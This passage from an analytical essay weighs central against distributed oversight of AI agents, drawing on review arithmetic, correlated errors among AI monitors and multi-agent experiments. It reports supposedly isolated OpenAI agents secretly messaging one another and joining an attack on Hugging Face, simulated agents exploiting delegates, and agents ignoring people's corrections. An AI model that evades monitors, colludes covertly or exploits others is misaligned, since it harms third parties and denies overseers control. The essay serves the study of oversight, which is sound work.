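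Ruan and Zhang's planned experiment with AgentCity, the system they propose, will not resolve the matter. One of its measures, the "endogenous compliance premium", compares agents under rules that a blockchain enforces with agents that only have norms in their prompts, so a positive result could come entirely from the stronger enforcement.

### The experiment with language-model agents

In 2025, Hugo Dante repeated the 1992 experiment with language-model agents in place of people. According to Ruan and Zhang, groups of five agents reached 100 per cent efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but failed when they could only communicate. Dante describes the outcome in the dissertation *Behavior in Silico* as reproducing the central results of the original. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because part of the original's interest was that people can sometimes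 keep agreements nobody enforces. If the agents needed enforcement, they differed from people on that point.

Communication seems to help agents conserve shared resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), the simulation behind the survival rate of below 54 per cent, agents that could talk overused their shared resource 21 per cent less. A later simulation, *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), let agents coordinate by imitating successful neighbours or agreeing on group norms. Without either, the agents quickly exhausted the resource in every environment. The paper warns that such results are sensitive to prompt wording, and that a single renewable resource is much simpler than real institutions.

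So the agents needed some form of coordination, and in Dante's case some means of punishment. Neither finding shows that the coordination had to come from the agents, because the single owner behind each simulation could have told every agent to cooperate. The replication also calls for caution because the 1992 experiment is famous and the models may well have been trained on accounts of it. An agent that recognises the game might reproduce the published result without showing how it would behave in an unfamiliar one.

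### What carries over to agents

Hayek wrote about allocating resources, while much of AI governance concerns limits on harm. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, breaks Hayek's argument into five conditions:

- relevant knowledge is spread across many people;
- much of it is local and hard to put into words;
- circumstances change quickly;
- prices compress what people need to know from elsewhere;
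- competition and property rights exist, without which prices could not do this.

Gogoll then applies the argument to ethical problems inside software firms, where knowledge is just as scattered but there is no equivalent of a price to gather it. A developer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and regard this as a technical trade-off. A manager who would recognise this as a privacy problem may never have heard of the setting. Leaving the decision to the person on the spot does not help, because the developer doesn't see an ethical decision to make.

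Agents can have the same blind spot. If the traveller's assistant sends the airline ten thousand price requests, it may save its owner twenty dollars while slowing the site for everybody else. The assistant receives no information about the delay. The airline could signal the delay by charging for each request, and Tomašev and colleagues think such markets can align agents' incentives. But when harms fall on people outside the transaction, neither party has a reason to set the charge, so some other body would have to.

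Hayek's concession about scientific knowledge matters more for AI safety than for his example of the tin market. Whether a certain instruction makes a model reveal passport numbers is a general fact about the model. It will be much the same at the guesthouse and at the airport hotel, so one competent tester can discover it for everyone. A fixed central rule against disclosing passport numbers therefore loses little local knowledge, unlike a fixed central cut-off time for late arrivals.

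The second difference is that agents leave records. Hayek's shipper carried much of the relevant knowledge in his head, whereas an agent's messages and tool calls are already text, which is easy to copy. A central body also no longer has to reduce this information to averages before reading it. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth, and that a coordinating agent could in principle deal with every participant directly, without layers of managers. They suggest that centralised systems of agents may be less inefficient than centralised human organisations. The argument from local knowledge is therefore weakest when applied to an orchestrator, which can read everything its workers produce.

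But a log contains only what reached the agent. If the guesthouse owner knows that the night porter is ill this week and nobody tells the booking agent, the logs won't show it. Records can also sit unread or misunderstood, as OpenAI's did for weeks after the Medicare breach. Gogoll's developer had full access to the 72-hour setting and still missed what it meant. Logs are easy to collect, which weakens Hayek's objection to statistics, but someone who understands the circumstances is still needed.

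The transfer from Ostrom's groups is more doubtful. Her participants were few, and the same people met again in the next round, so a cheat had to live with the consequences. An owner can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy. In AgentCity, each agent begins with a reputation of 0.5, which changes after every task:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × score for the task

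The constant λ sets how much the past counts. If λ were 0.8, an agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.2 would need three perfect scores in a row to get back above 0.5, while a new copy would start at 0.5. Copies also distort voting, because AgentCity gives each agent one vote, so an owner with a hundred copies would have a hundred votes.

Ruan and Zhang anticipate this by requiring a deposit for each new agent and making its human owner bear the penalties. This restores the stable participant that Ostrom's experiments relied on, but that participant is now the owner rather than the agent. Somebody must also establish who owns each agent. In AgentCity, the system supplies a registrar to do this, and the design assumes the registrar is trustworthy. Humans also set the constant λ and the size of the deposits, and agents cannot change them, so even this self-governing economy has a small fixed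 centre.

### How slowly a central rule changes

Critics also call central institutions slow and brittle. The EU was both slow and fairly quick in a single law, the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

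The ban went from amendment to application in 128 days, while companies have at least sixteen months from the same starting point before the first high-risk duties bind them. The difference is probably due largely to what the rules require. To ban one type of product, a legislature needs a definition and an enforcer. The high-risk duties require companies to test, document and monitor many different systems, and someone has to decide what counts as adequate testing for each. Hayek would expect the second task to take longer because it depends on far more knowledge of particular circumstances.

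The 128 days exclude the time the EU spent negotiating the amendment, so they understate how long it takes to make a new central rule. The postponement supports the charge of slowness, because companies will operate for years without duties that the EU adopted in 2024. But the EU also revised its timetable before those duties took effect, which the ossified legislature Dickinson describes would have struggled to do.

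A marketplace could have expelled nudification agents overnight by changing its terms. Their makers could then have moved to another marketplace, whereas the EU's ban applied in 27 countries on the same day.

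## Whether one overseer can keep up

A rule has little effect unless somebody notices when an agent breaks it. The hotel marketplace can use a one-sentence rule to forbid agents to disclose passport numbers, but finding the agents that disclose them anyway means checking a great many messages. Critics doubt that one overseer can do this for a large population of agents. They argue that as actions multiply, there are eventually more than the overseer can review, that a single checkpoint delays everything that must pass through it, and that if the checkpoint fails, the whole system either stops or runs unprotected. AI models could do some of the checking, but critics say these models tend to miss the same things as the agents they supervise.

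### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the marketplace has 500 agents, and each takes 12 consequential actions an hour, such as confirming a booking or issuing a refund. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can judge 30 an hour, so reviewing all 6,000 would take 200 reviewers at any given moment. Because the agents also work at night, the marketplace would need 600 reviewers a day, working eight-hour shifts, which would defeat the purpose of using agents.

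Some harms come from how agents interact, as when two hotels' agents settle on the same high price. To look for these, a reviewer has to consider agents in combination, and 500 agents form 124,750 possible pairs (500 × 499 ÷ 2). Doubling the number of agents to 1,000 would double the number of actions but roughly quadruple the number of pairs, to 499,500.

Nobody seriously proposes to review everything. The usual plan is for an automatic filter to flag a small share, say 1 per cent, and for people to look only at that:

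| What people review | Total | Staff for full review | Staff for a flagged 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 6,000 an hour | 200 at any moment | 2 at any moment |
| Possible pairs, two minutes each, once a day | 124,750 | 520 eight-hour shifts a day | about 5 shifts a day |

The filter greatly reduces the reviewers' workload, but its value depends on how well it picks out harmful actions. Suppose 30 of the 6,000 actions each hour are harmful. A filter that flagged 60 actions an hour at random would catch about one harmful action every three hours. A good filter that flagged the same number but caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions would send the reviewers 27 harmful actions and 33 false alarms each hour. It would still let through three harmful actions an hour, or 72 a day, which the reviewers could not stop because they would never see them.

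Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster, and in greater numbers, than human overseers can scrutinise. Overseers start to trust the automated output and stop forming an independent view of the task. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. Because approvals still arrive on time, this can go on for a long while before anything visibly fails.

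Reid's team recommend that organisations budget reviewers' attention by setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It should also insert known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. On the figures above, ten reviewers who checked every action could support 25 agents. That limit is severe, but a marketplace could impose it only for actions it cared enough about, such as large refunds.

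None of this arithmetic depends on having one overseer. The 6,000 actions need 200 reviewers whether those people work for the marketplace or for the separate hotels. Dividing the work helps if local reviewers are quicker, as a guesthouse owner may be when a booking looks odd for the time of year, but it wastes capacity if one hotel's reviewers sit idle while another's have too much to check. A centre can also reduce the number of links to watch, from a possible 124,750 to 500, if every message has to pass through the marketplace. Saturation is a strong argument against relying on human review at this volume, whether oversight is centralised or divided.

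### Waiting for the checkpoint, and losing it

An automated checkpoint is much faster than a person, but it can still fall behind. Under the standard formula for a single queue, where both arrivals and checking times vary at random, the average time an action spends at the checkpoint is:

time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

When 6,000 actions arrive an hour and the checkpoint has a capacity of 7,000, each action takes an average of 3.6 seconds to get through. With a capacity of 6,100, it takes 36 seconds. With a capacity of 6,000, the queue grows without limit, even though capacity matches the arrival rate. The two human reviewers in the table can judge 60 flagged actions an hour, exactly as many as arrive, so they can never clear a backlog and the marketplace would need a third reviewer.

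A central authority can avoid much of this delay by running several checkers in parallel under the same rules, or by letting actions proceed and inspecting them afterwards. The argument about delay therefore applies mainly to orchestrators and platforms that approve actions in advance.

A checkpoint can also break. One that works 99.9 per cent of the time is out of service for nearly nine hours a year, during which about 52,600 actions would either stop or go through unchecked. A second checkpoint that failed independently would cut the time without any cover to about half a minute a year. (That is optimistic, because two copies of the same software often fail together.)

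Distributing the checks does not automatically make the trip more robust. If the conference trip needs approval from checkpoints at all four firms, and each checkpoint works 99.9 per cent of the time, at least one will be down for about 35 hours a year. Distribution helps only if the traveller's assistant can avoid a checkpoint that is down, for instance by booking with another airline.

Spare copies of the overseer do not protect against capture. If an intruder or a corrupt official changes the central rule, every copy will enforce the new one. This seems the most serious version of the single-point-of-failure argument, because the problem is specific to having one authority and more equipment does not fix it.

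### The largest experiment on coordination

These arguments are mostly reasoning from first principles. The best evidence on whether a controlling agent helps or gets in the way comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures on six benchmarks. (Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks.) The architectures were:

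- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose outputs a program joins together without comparing them;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate over several rounds and settle on an answer;
- a central team, in which an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct exchanges between the workers.

Every architecture had the same prompts, the same tools and the same total number of tokens (words or parts of words) for reasoning, about 4,800 per attempt on average. Without equal totals, teams would have an advantage simply from doing more work. With them, any tokens a team uses for messages leave fewer for the task.

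| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Central | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns of reasoning per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Extra turns over a single agent | none | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The orchestrator made almost no difference to overall success. The overall success rates seem to average only four of the six benchmarks; averaging all six gives about 46 per cent for the single agent and 44 per cent for the central team. Coordination of any kind added time, but the central team took only slightly more turns than the decentralised one, so there is little sign of a special bottleneck at the centre.

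The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table gives the change in success relative to a single agent on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Single agent's success | Central | Decentralised | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
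| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft, a building game | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On the sixth benchmark, which tested command-line work, central coordination reduced success by 19.2 per cent, while independent agents raised it by 1.7 per cent. The hybrid team gained 73.1 per cent on financial analysis. It lost 39.1 per cent on planning, the smallest loss of any team on that task.

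Kim and colleagues attribute the extremes to whether the work can be divided. A financial question splits naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, so three agents can work at once and the orchestrator can combine what they find. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished in three turns. A centrally coordinated team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, while the third did the only necessary step.

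This suggests that an orchestrator would partly suit the conference trip. Flights and hotels can be searched at the same time, but the hotel dates depend on which flight the assistant books.

### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

People who favour central oversight will probably quote the bottom row of the first table, where independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and the central team only 4.4 times. The central team's figure is lower because the orchestrator caught mistakes before they reached the final answer. These figures, which Kim and colleagues estimate from records of each run, reflect how much extra work coordination failures create, not how many times more answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues also calculate a simpler ratio, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. On the overall success rates above, it is 1.18 for independent agents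 and 1.01 for the central team.

The independent agents are also the wrong comparison for a debate about centralisation, because nobody checked their work. The gap between 17.2 and 4.4 mainly shows that checking helps. The fair comparison is between the orchestrator's 4.4 and the 7.8 of the decentralised team, whose members checked one another. A breakdown by type of error gives a similar result. Single agents left out something established earlier in 15.8 to 25.2 per cent of cases, the decentralised team in 11.2 per cent and the central team in 8.3 per cent. For calculation errors, the two teams tied at 18.3 per cent. Overall, the orchestrator was somewhat better at catching mistakes than a group of peers, and both were much better than no checking.

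Kim and colleagues then tested whether error amplification predicted success, using a regression that also included the model's ability, the number of tools and several measures of coordination, and found that it did not. The direct effect of error amplification and its interaction with the number of tools were both tiny and well within what chance could produce (p = 0.658 and p = 0.332). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.022), but not after a correction for testing 19 predictors. They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between architectures better than the spread of errors does.

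Even that conclusion may be too firm. The regression uses one amplification figure per architecture across all six benchmarks, and does the same for overhead, efficiency and the other measures of coordination. With only five architectures, it can hardly separate the effects of these measures. A simpler result held up best: adding agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and weaker ones. Newer models have overtaken all of them, so a single agent presumably now exceeds 45 per cent on more tasks.

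In 13 configurations that combined stronger and weaker models on the web research task, centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams did 2 points better. This fits the critics' view that central control copes badly with variety, though 13 configurations on one task are weak evidence.

The study also found that turns of reasoning grew faster than the number of agents. Its fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, compared with 7.2 for one agent. The largest teams in the study had nine members, so the result offers almost no guide to a marketplace with 500 agents, where most work on separate bookings and don't need to confer.

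### A smaller comparison with the opposite labels

In *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, a 2025 AI research conference paper, Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee reported a more direct test of where to put the checks. They built a chain of three agents to answer questions from Wikipedia. The first classified the question, the second retrieved material and drafted an answer, and the third condensed it.

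They describe central governance in general as one controller that assigns tasks, coordinates the agents and evaluates the result. In the experiment, "central" meant something much narrower, a single check on the final answer. Under distributed governance, each agent checked its own output and tried again if it fell short. The hybrid checked more or less depending on how confident the system was in the retrieved material. All three versions answered the same 50 questions:

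| | Central | Distributed | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average runtime, in seconds | 22.0 | 102.4 | 20.87 |
| Transparency | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Task completion | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Relevance of the answer | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The central version was more than four times as fast as the distributed one, the opposite of what critics of central checkpoints predict. It was faster because it checked once instead of after every step. It would have lost much of that advantage if the overseer had inspected each agent's work, and the distributed version would have gained it by having its agents check only the last step. The comparison therefore shows how much frequent checking slows the work, but it is little help in deciding who should do the checking.

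The quality scores are weak evidence. A language model awarded them on a scale from 0 to 1, and Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee report only averages, with no margin of error. The gap of 0.01 in task completion is equivalent to one of the 50 answers scoring half a point higher. The transparency gap of 0.18 is large enough to take more seriously. But the transparency score measures how clearly the agents explained their reasoning, and agents that stop to check each step naturally produce more explanation. A higher score does not show that a person could find the cause of a fault more easily, and Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee say that faults in distributed systems take longer to trace.

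They also warn that a central controller can become a bottleneck and that its failure may stop the system. Both warnings are plausible, but their experiment did not test them because it never overloaded the final check or switched it off.

In both this study and the much larger one by Kim and colleagues, one research team owned every agent, wrote every prompt and could read every message. Both studies test orchestration inside a single firm. Neither included an agent whose owner wanted a different outcome, or a platform or regulator overseeing other people's systems.

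### Supervisors with the same blind spots

If people cannot review 6,000 actions an hour, the obvious replacement is another AI model. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, object that supervising models "share the same representational substrate" as the agents they monitor. They mean that developers build supervisors and agents in similar ways from similar data, so the two are likely to have similar weaknesses. If the booking agent mistakes a forged refund request for a real one, a supervisor built on a related model may well accept it too. The paper reports no experiment, but others have since measured the effect.

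*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models. Reid and colleagues report its finding that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The paper found the most overlap among accurate models and among those with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

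Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of false claims would then together miss 1 per cent. If ρ were 0.36, they would together miss 4.2 per cent.

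Applied to the marketplace, with 720 harmful actions a day, the formula gives:

| Checkers | Harmful actions missed per day |
|---|---|
| One, missing 10% | 72 |
| Two, each missing 10%, unrelated errors | 7 |
| Two, each missing 10%, correlation 0.26 | 24 |
| Two, each missing 10%, correlation 0.36 | 31 |
| Two, each missing 5%, correlation 0.36 | 14 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 between the errors of 15 openly available models that judged the same claims. The higher figure is for pairs from the same family, and the lower is for pairs from different families. To get these figures, they used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Mixing families hardly helped in practice. Both models accepted 9.8 per cent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 per cent in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier,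 mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The table suggests this is because halving each checker's error rate reduces shared errors more than the change in correlation does. An overseer choosing a second model should probably prioritise accuracy over a different manufacturer.

Adding more judges has limits too. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models carries only about two votes' worth of independent information.

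Shared errors also weaken the plan to flag 1 per cent of actions cheaply and examine those more closely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap classifiers with ordinary language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made about essays, chat replies and similar material. When one classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 per cent of the time, and for the other classifier the figure was 86.5 per cent. Unrelated errors would have produced about 50 per cent. Passing uncertain cases from a classifier to a language model saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The size of the effect may differ for agents, because spotting fraud is a different task from grading essays.

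Reid and colleagues describe a case in which agents from different companies still shared a mistake. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat, one agent referred in 2025 to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another created an empty file with a suitable name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there was none. In an earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this tendency of agents to reinforce one another's errors conformity bias, and distinguish it from the failures of agents built on similar models. A varied set of supervisors gives partial protection against the failures of similar models but does not protect against conformity bias.

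Decentralisation does not remove the problem. If hotels supervise one another's agents and most of them rent models from the same few companies, their checks will overlap just as much. A central body that required everybody to use its preferred checker would create a further danger by spreading that checker's blind spots everywhere. But a central body is also well placed to find out which models the agents use and choose its supervisor accordingly. Either kind of overseer can add checks that involve no model, such as a fixed two-hundred-dollar limit on automatic refunds, which works however convincing the request is.

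### Authority without sight

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows that an overseer can fail to control agents even inside one firm, where it has full formal power over them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

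A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs, but OpenAI expected none of them to be in contact. An overseer who believes that agents cannot communicate has no reason to assign anyone to read their messages. Reading 70,000 messages over five days, at two minutes each, would have kept about 20 reviewers busy around the clock. A company of OpenAI's size could have arranged that if it had known there were messages to read.

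OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board. On 5 July the company opened a security incident over related activity, but the people leading the response did not know about the board or what the communication meant. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July. The information had been inside the company for about seven weeks without reaching the people who could act on it, much as Hayek would have expected of a large central office.

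Reconstructing events afterwards was also hard. Three investigators, from the independent evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Even a retrospective review, with the owner's cooperation and no bookings waiting, was constrained by the limits of both human attention and AI supervisors.

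The incident leaves open whether a central overseer could have kept up. OpenAI ran the evaluation with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and closer monitoring might have caught the activity in May. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary of the same title that the investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were. However, the case counts against the assumption that an owner with full authority over its agents will see what they do. Hugging Face, which had no authority over them, publicly reported the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

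## Why large governing bodies may answer less to their members

An overseer that could keep up with every agent might still treat its members badly. If the hotel marketplace read every message in time, it could stop false bookings, but it could also work out which guesthouses depend on it most and raise their commission first. The hotels' main defence is to leave. Critics argue that this defence weakens as a platform grows, because a marketplace with ten thousand hotels loses little when one leaves.

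Mukhopadhyay and colleagues formalised this intuition in October 2026. Their algebraic model makes the argument's assumptions easier to see, and some of them fit real platforms poorly.

### Why members join

In the model, every agent bears an organising cost each round, such as the cost of checking the identity of the agents it deals with. Agents can share this cost by forming a group. One member, the centre, takes the decisions, and the others, called delegates, hand control to it. The number of members, including the centre, is m, and the group's total cost per round is K(m). Members split it equally:

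c(m) = K(m) ÷ m

The model assumes economies of scale, so c(m) never rises as the group grows. Each delegate also loses ℓ per round by giving up control of its own decisions, a loss the centre avoids. Joining an honest group therefore pays when the saving is at least as large as that loss:

c(1) − c(m) ≥ ℓ

The participation threshold, m_min, is the smallest group of two or more that passes this test. The calculation is simplest when the total cost, κ, is the same however many members share it. Each member then pays κ ÷ m, and the test becomes m ≥ κ ÷ (κ − ℓ). Shared software can come close to having a fixed cost, since an identity-checking service costs about the same to build for five hotels as for fifty.

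### What the centre loses when a member leaves

The centre can exploit a delegate by taking an amount d from it every round. This could represent an unfair fee, or favouritism that harms one member and benefits the centre. Delegates cannot leave for L rounds, a period called an epoch. After each round the game continues with probability δ, so the centre gives less weight to later payoffs.

When the epoch ends, an exploited delegate leaves with probability α, which is the chance that it notices the exploitation multiplied by the chance that it then leaves. If half of exploited hotels notice and half of those leave, α is 0.25.

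Exploiting one delegate for a whole epoch brings the centre:

gain = d + δd + … + δ^(L−1)d = d(1 − δ^L) ÷ (1 − δ)

If the delegate leaves, fewer members share the cost and the centre's own share rises by D(m) = c(m−1) − c(m). That loss begins only after L rounds, but it lasts for the rest of the game:

expected loss = αδ^L D(m) ÷ (1 − δ)

The centre has no reason to exploit anyone if the loss is at least as large as the gain. Both sides contain 1 ÷ (1 − δ), which cancels, leaving the accountability condition:

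αδ^L D(m) ≥ d(1 − δ^L)

With a fixed total cost, D(m) equals κ ÷ (m(m − 1)), so the condition becomes:

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L ÷ (d(1 − δ^L))

The left side grows roughly with the square of the group's size, while the right side does not depend on size, so a group can be accountable only up to a maximum size, m_max. Members join because of the average saving, which grows with the group, but the centre behaves well because of what one more member saves it, which shrinks as the group grows.

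Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that a centre cannot get round the condition by exploiting many delegates at once or by waiting until late in the epoch. The centre loses more from each further departure than from the one before, and starting late gives it fewer rounds of gain for the same later loss.

### Three to seven members

The paper's main example sets κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99, L = 5 and α = 1. The participation threshold is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so a group needs at least three members. For the upper limit, δ^L is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and the right side of the condition is 0.951 ÷ (0.4 × 0.049), or about 48.5. The largest group that meets the condition has seven members, because 7 × 6 = 42 is below 48.5 and 8 × 7 = 56 is above it.

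The same numbers give the following values at different sizes:

| Members | Delegate's gain per round from an honest centre | Rise in the centre's share if one member leaves | Centre's expected loss in total | Centre's gain from exploiting one delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.500 | 47.5 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.167 | 15.8 | 1.96 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 1.96 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.018 | 1.70 | 1.96 |
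| 14 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.52 | 1.96 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 1.96 |

A delegate does best in the group of 30 if the centre is honest, but the centre has the least reason to be honest in a group of that size. By the same arithmetic, the centre's most profitable one-off move would be to exploit 23 of its 29 delegates and spare six. This would shrink the group to seven, at which point the centre would lose more than it gained by exploiting another delegate.

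Dividing 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires between five and ten centres. Four groups of seven would hold only 28 agents, and more than ten groups would leave some with fewer than three. Accountable governance in the model is therefore polycentric because of the limit on group size, whereas the 1961 essay's reason was that public problems come in different sizes.

The limit of seven depends on the values assumed in the model. If exploitation brought the centre only 0.2 a round, the limit would be ten, and if it brought 1.0, the limit would be four. If exploitation brought 1.0 and the delegation cost were 0.8, groups would need at least five members to be worth joining and at most four to be accountable, so no size would satisfy both conditions. In the model, larger groups are harder to keep accountable, but the exact limit depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a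 real platform.

### Ten simulated societies

The conditions describe which groups could be accountable but do not predict that agents will form them. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore ran five matched pairs of simulations with the numbers above. Each simulation had 30 agents built on GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-6 Sol, and lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. In one simulation of each pair, a randomly chosen agent began as the centre of all 30. In the other, the agents began independently and could volunteer to lead.

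Every agent had instructions to maximise its own total payoff. An exploited delegate always noticed and had to leave at the end of the epoch. It could later return to the same centre if a hidden draw with even odds allowed it. Agents could not talk to one another or see whether a centre had exploited anyone else.

| | One centre at the start | No centre at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
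| Agents' time in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the surplus | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share of the surplus | −4.4% | 8.1% |

An epoch counted as polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. This test is lenient, because an epoch with two groups of three, one group of 14 and ten agents on their own would pass even though most agents would be outside the accountable range. A group within that range can also have an exploitative centre. Every run became polycentric at some point, and one stayed so for ten epochs in a row, but groups kept growing past seven members (some reached 14), losing members and forming again.

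The surplus is what agents gained compared with bearing all their costs alone. Centres took nearly all of it. In runs that began with one centre, they took more than the whole surplus, so delegates as a group would have been better off never joining. This follows from the chosen parameter values, which leave an exploited delegate 1/m behind an independent agent each round, whatever the size of the group. Delegates did somewhat better when nobody began in charge. They came out ahead in all five of those runs, but behind in four of the five that began with one centre.

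Several competing centres therefore did not protect members very well. Critics who use the model to argue for many governors must account for the 91.9 per cent figure. The simulations also included no honest or audited central body for comparison, so they do not show how much better a different kind of single centre might have done.

### The same decisions, put to a larger model

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Sol the decisions Luna had faced after the start, with the same information and history but without Luna's answers. Sol's choices did not alter the runs. Luna volunteered to lead in 96.5 per cent of 4,551 cases and Sol in 99.2 per cent. They differed more in how often they chose to exploit more delegates. Across 1,988 decisions by centres, Luna began exploiting at least one more delegate 31.8 per cent of the time and Sol 41.8 per cent.

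These decisions also test the model's central prediction, that exit restrains a centre in groups of up to seven members but not in larger ones. In groups of three to seven, Luna began new exploitation in 20.8 per cent of cases and Sol in 31.5 per cent. In larger groups, the figures were 28.0 and 44.0 per cent. Both began exploitation more often in larger groups, as predicted, but the rates did not change sharply at seven, and exploitation was common even where, under the theory, it should not benefit the centre.

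The agents' written explanations suggest why. In 440 cases, Sol exploited and Luna did not. A statistical analysis of the wording in those cases gave the long-term cost of losing members 67.3 per cent of the weight in Luna's explanations and 3.3 per cent in Sol's. Sol's explanations mostly concerned turnover: members would leave, but others would arrive or come back. This theme had 64.5 per cent of the weight for Sol and 15.0 per cent for Luna. (What a model writes about a decision may not be what produced it, as the paper acknowledges.)

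Sol's reasoning had some basis in the simulation, where delegates who had just left one centre were looking for another. But the formula for m_max assumes that nobody ever replaces a departing member. If a replacement instead arrives one epoch later, the centre's loss lasts only as long as its gain did, and the accountability condition becomes αδ^L D(m) ≥ d. With the paper's numbers, only a group of two meets this condition, and a group of two is not worth joining. Even a fairly small marketplace loses little when a hotel leaves if other hotels are waiting to list.

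### What a member is worth

In the model, the centre benefits from an honest relationship with a member only by sharing costs, as a cooperative funded by membership dues would. Most commercial platforms also earn something from each member. When a hotel leaves a marketplace, the marketplace loses that hotel's commission, however many hotels it lists.

Without replacement, adding even a small commission to the model removes the size limit. With the numbers above, a commission of about 0.021 per delegate per round makes exploitation unprofitable in a group of any size. That is roughly a twentieth of the 0.4 that the centre could take by exploiting a delegate. If a replacement arrives after one epoch, the commission has to reach 0.42 to have the same effect in a very large group, which is more than the centre gains from exploitation.

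Some members are also worth more to a large platform than to a small one. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) models a platform that hosts agents from outside developers. A payment-and-identity agent may earn little itself but turn several agents that can only recommend purchases into a system that can complete them. The more agents rely on it, the more the platform loses if it leaves. Its developer could bargain hard with a platform of any size, while one guesthouse among thousands could not.

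The claim that large governing bodies answer less to their members holds best where members are interchangeable and each brings in little income. Large bodies often meet these conditions, but a small platform can too, so the claim is too simple.

### Locked in to one platform

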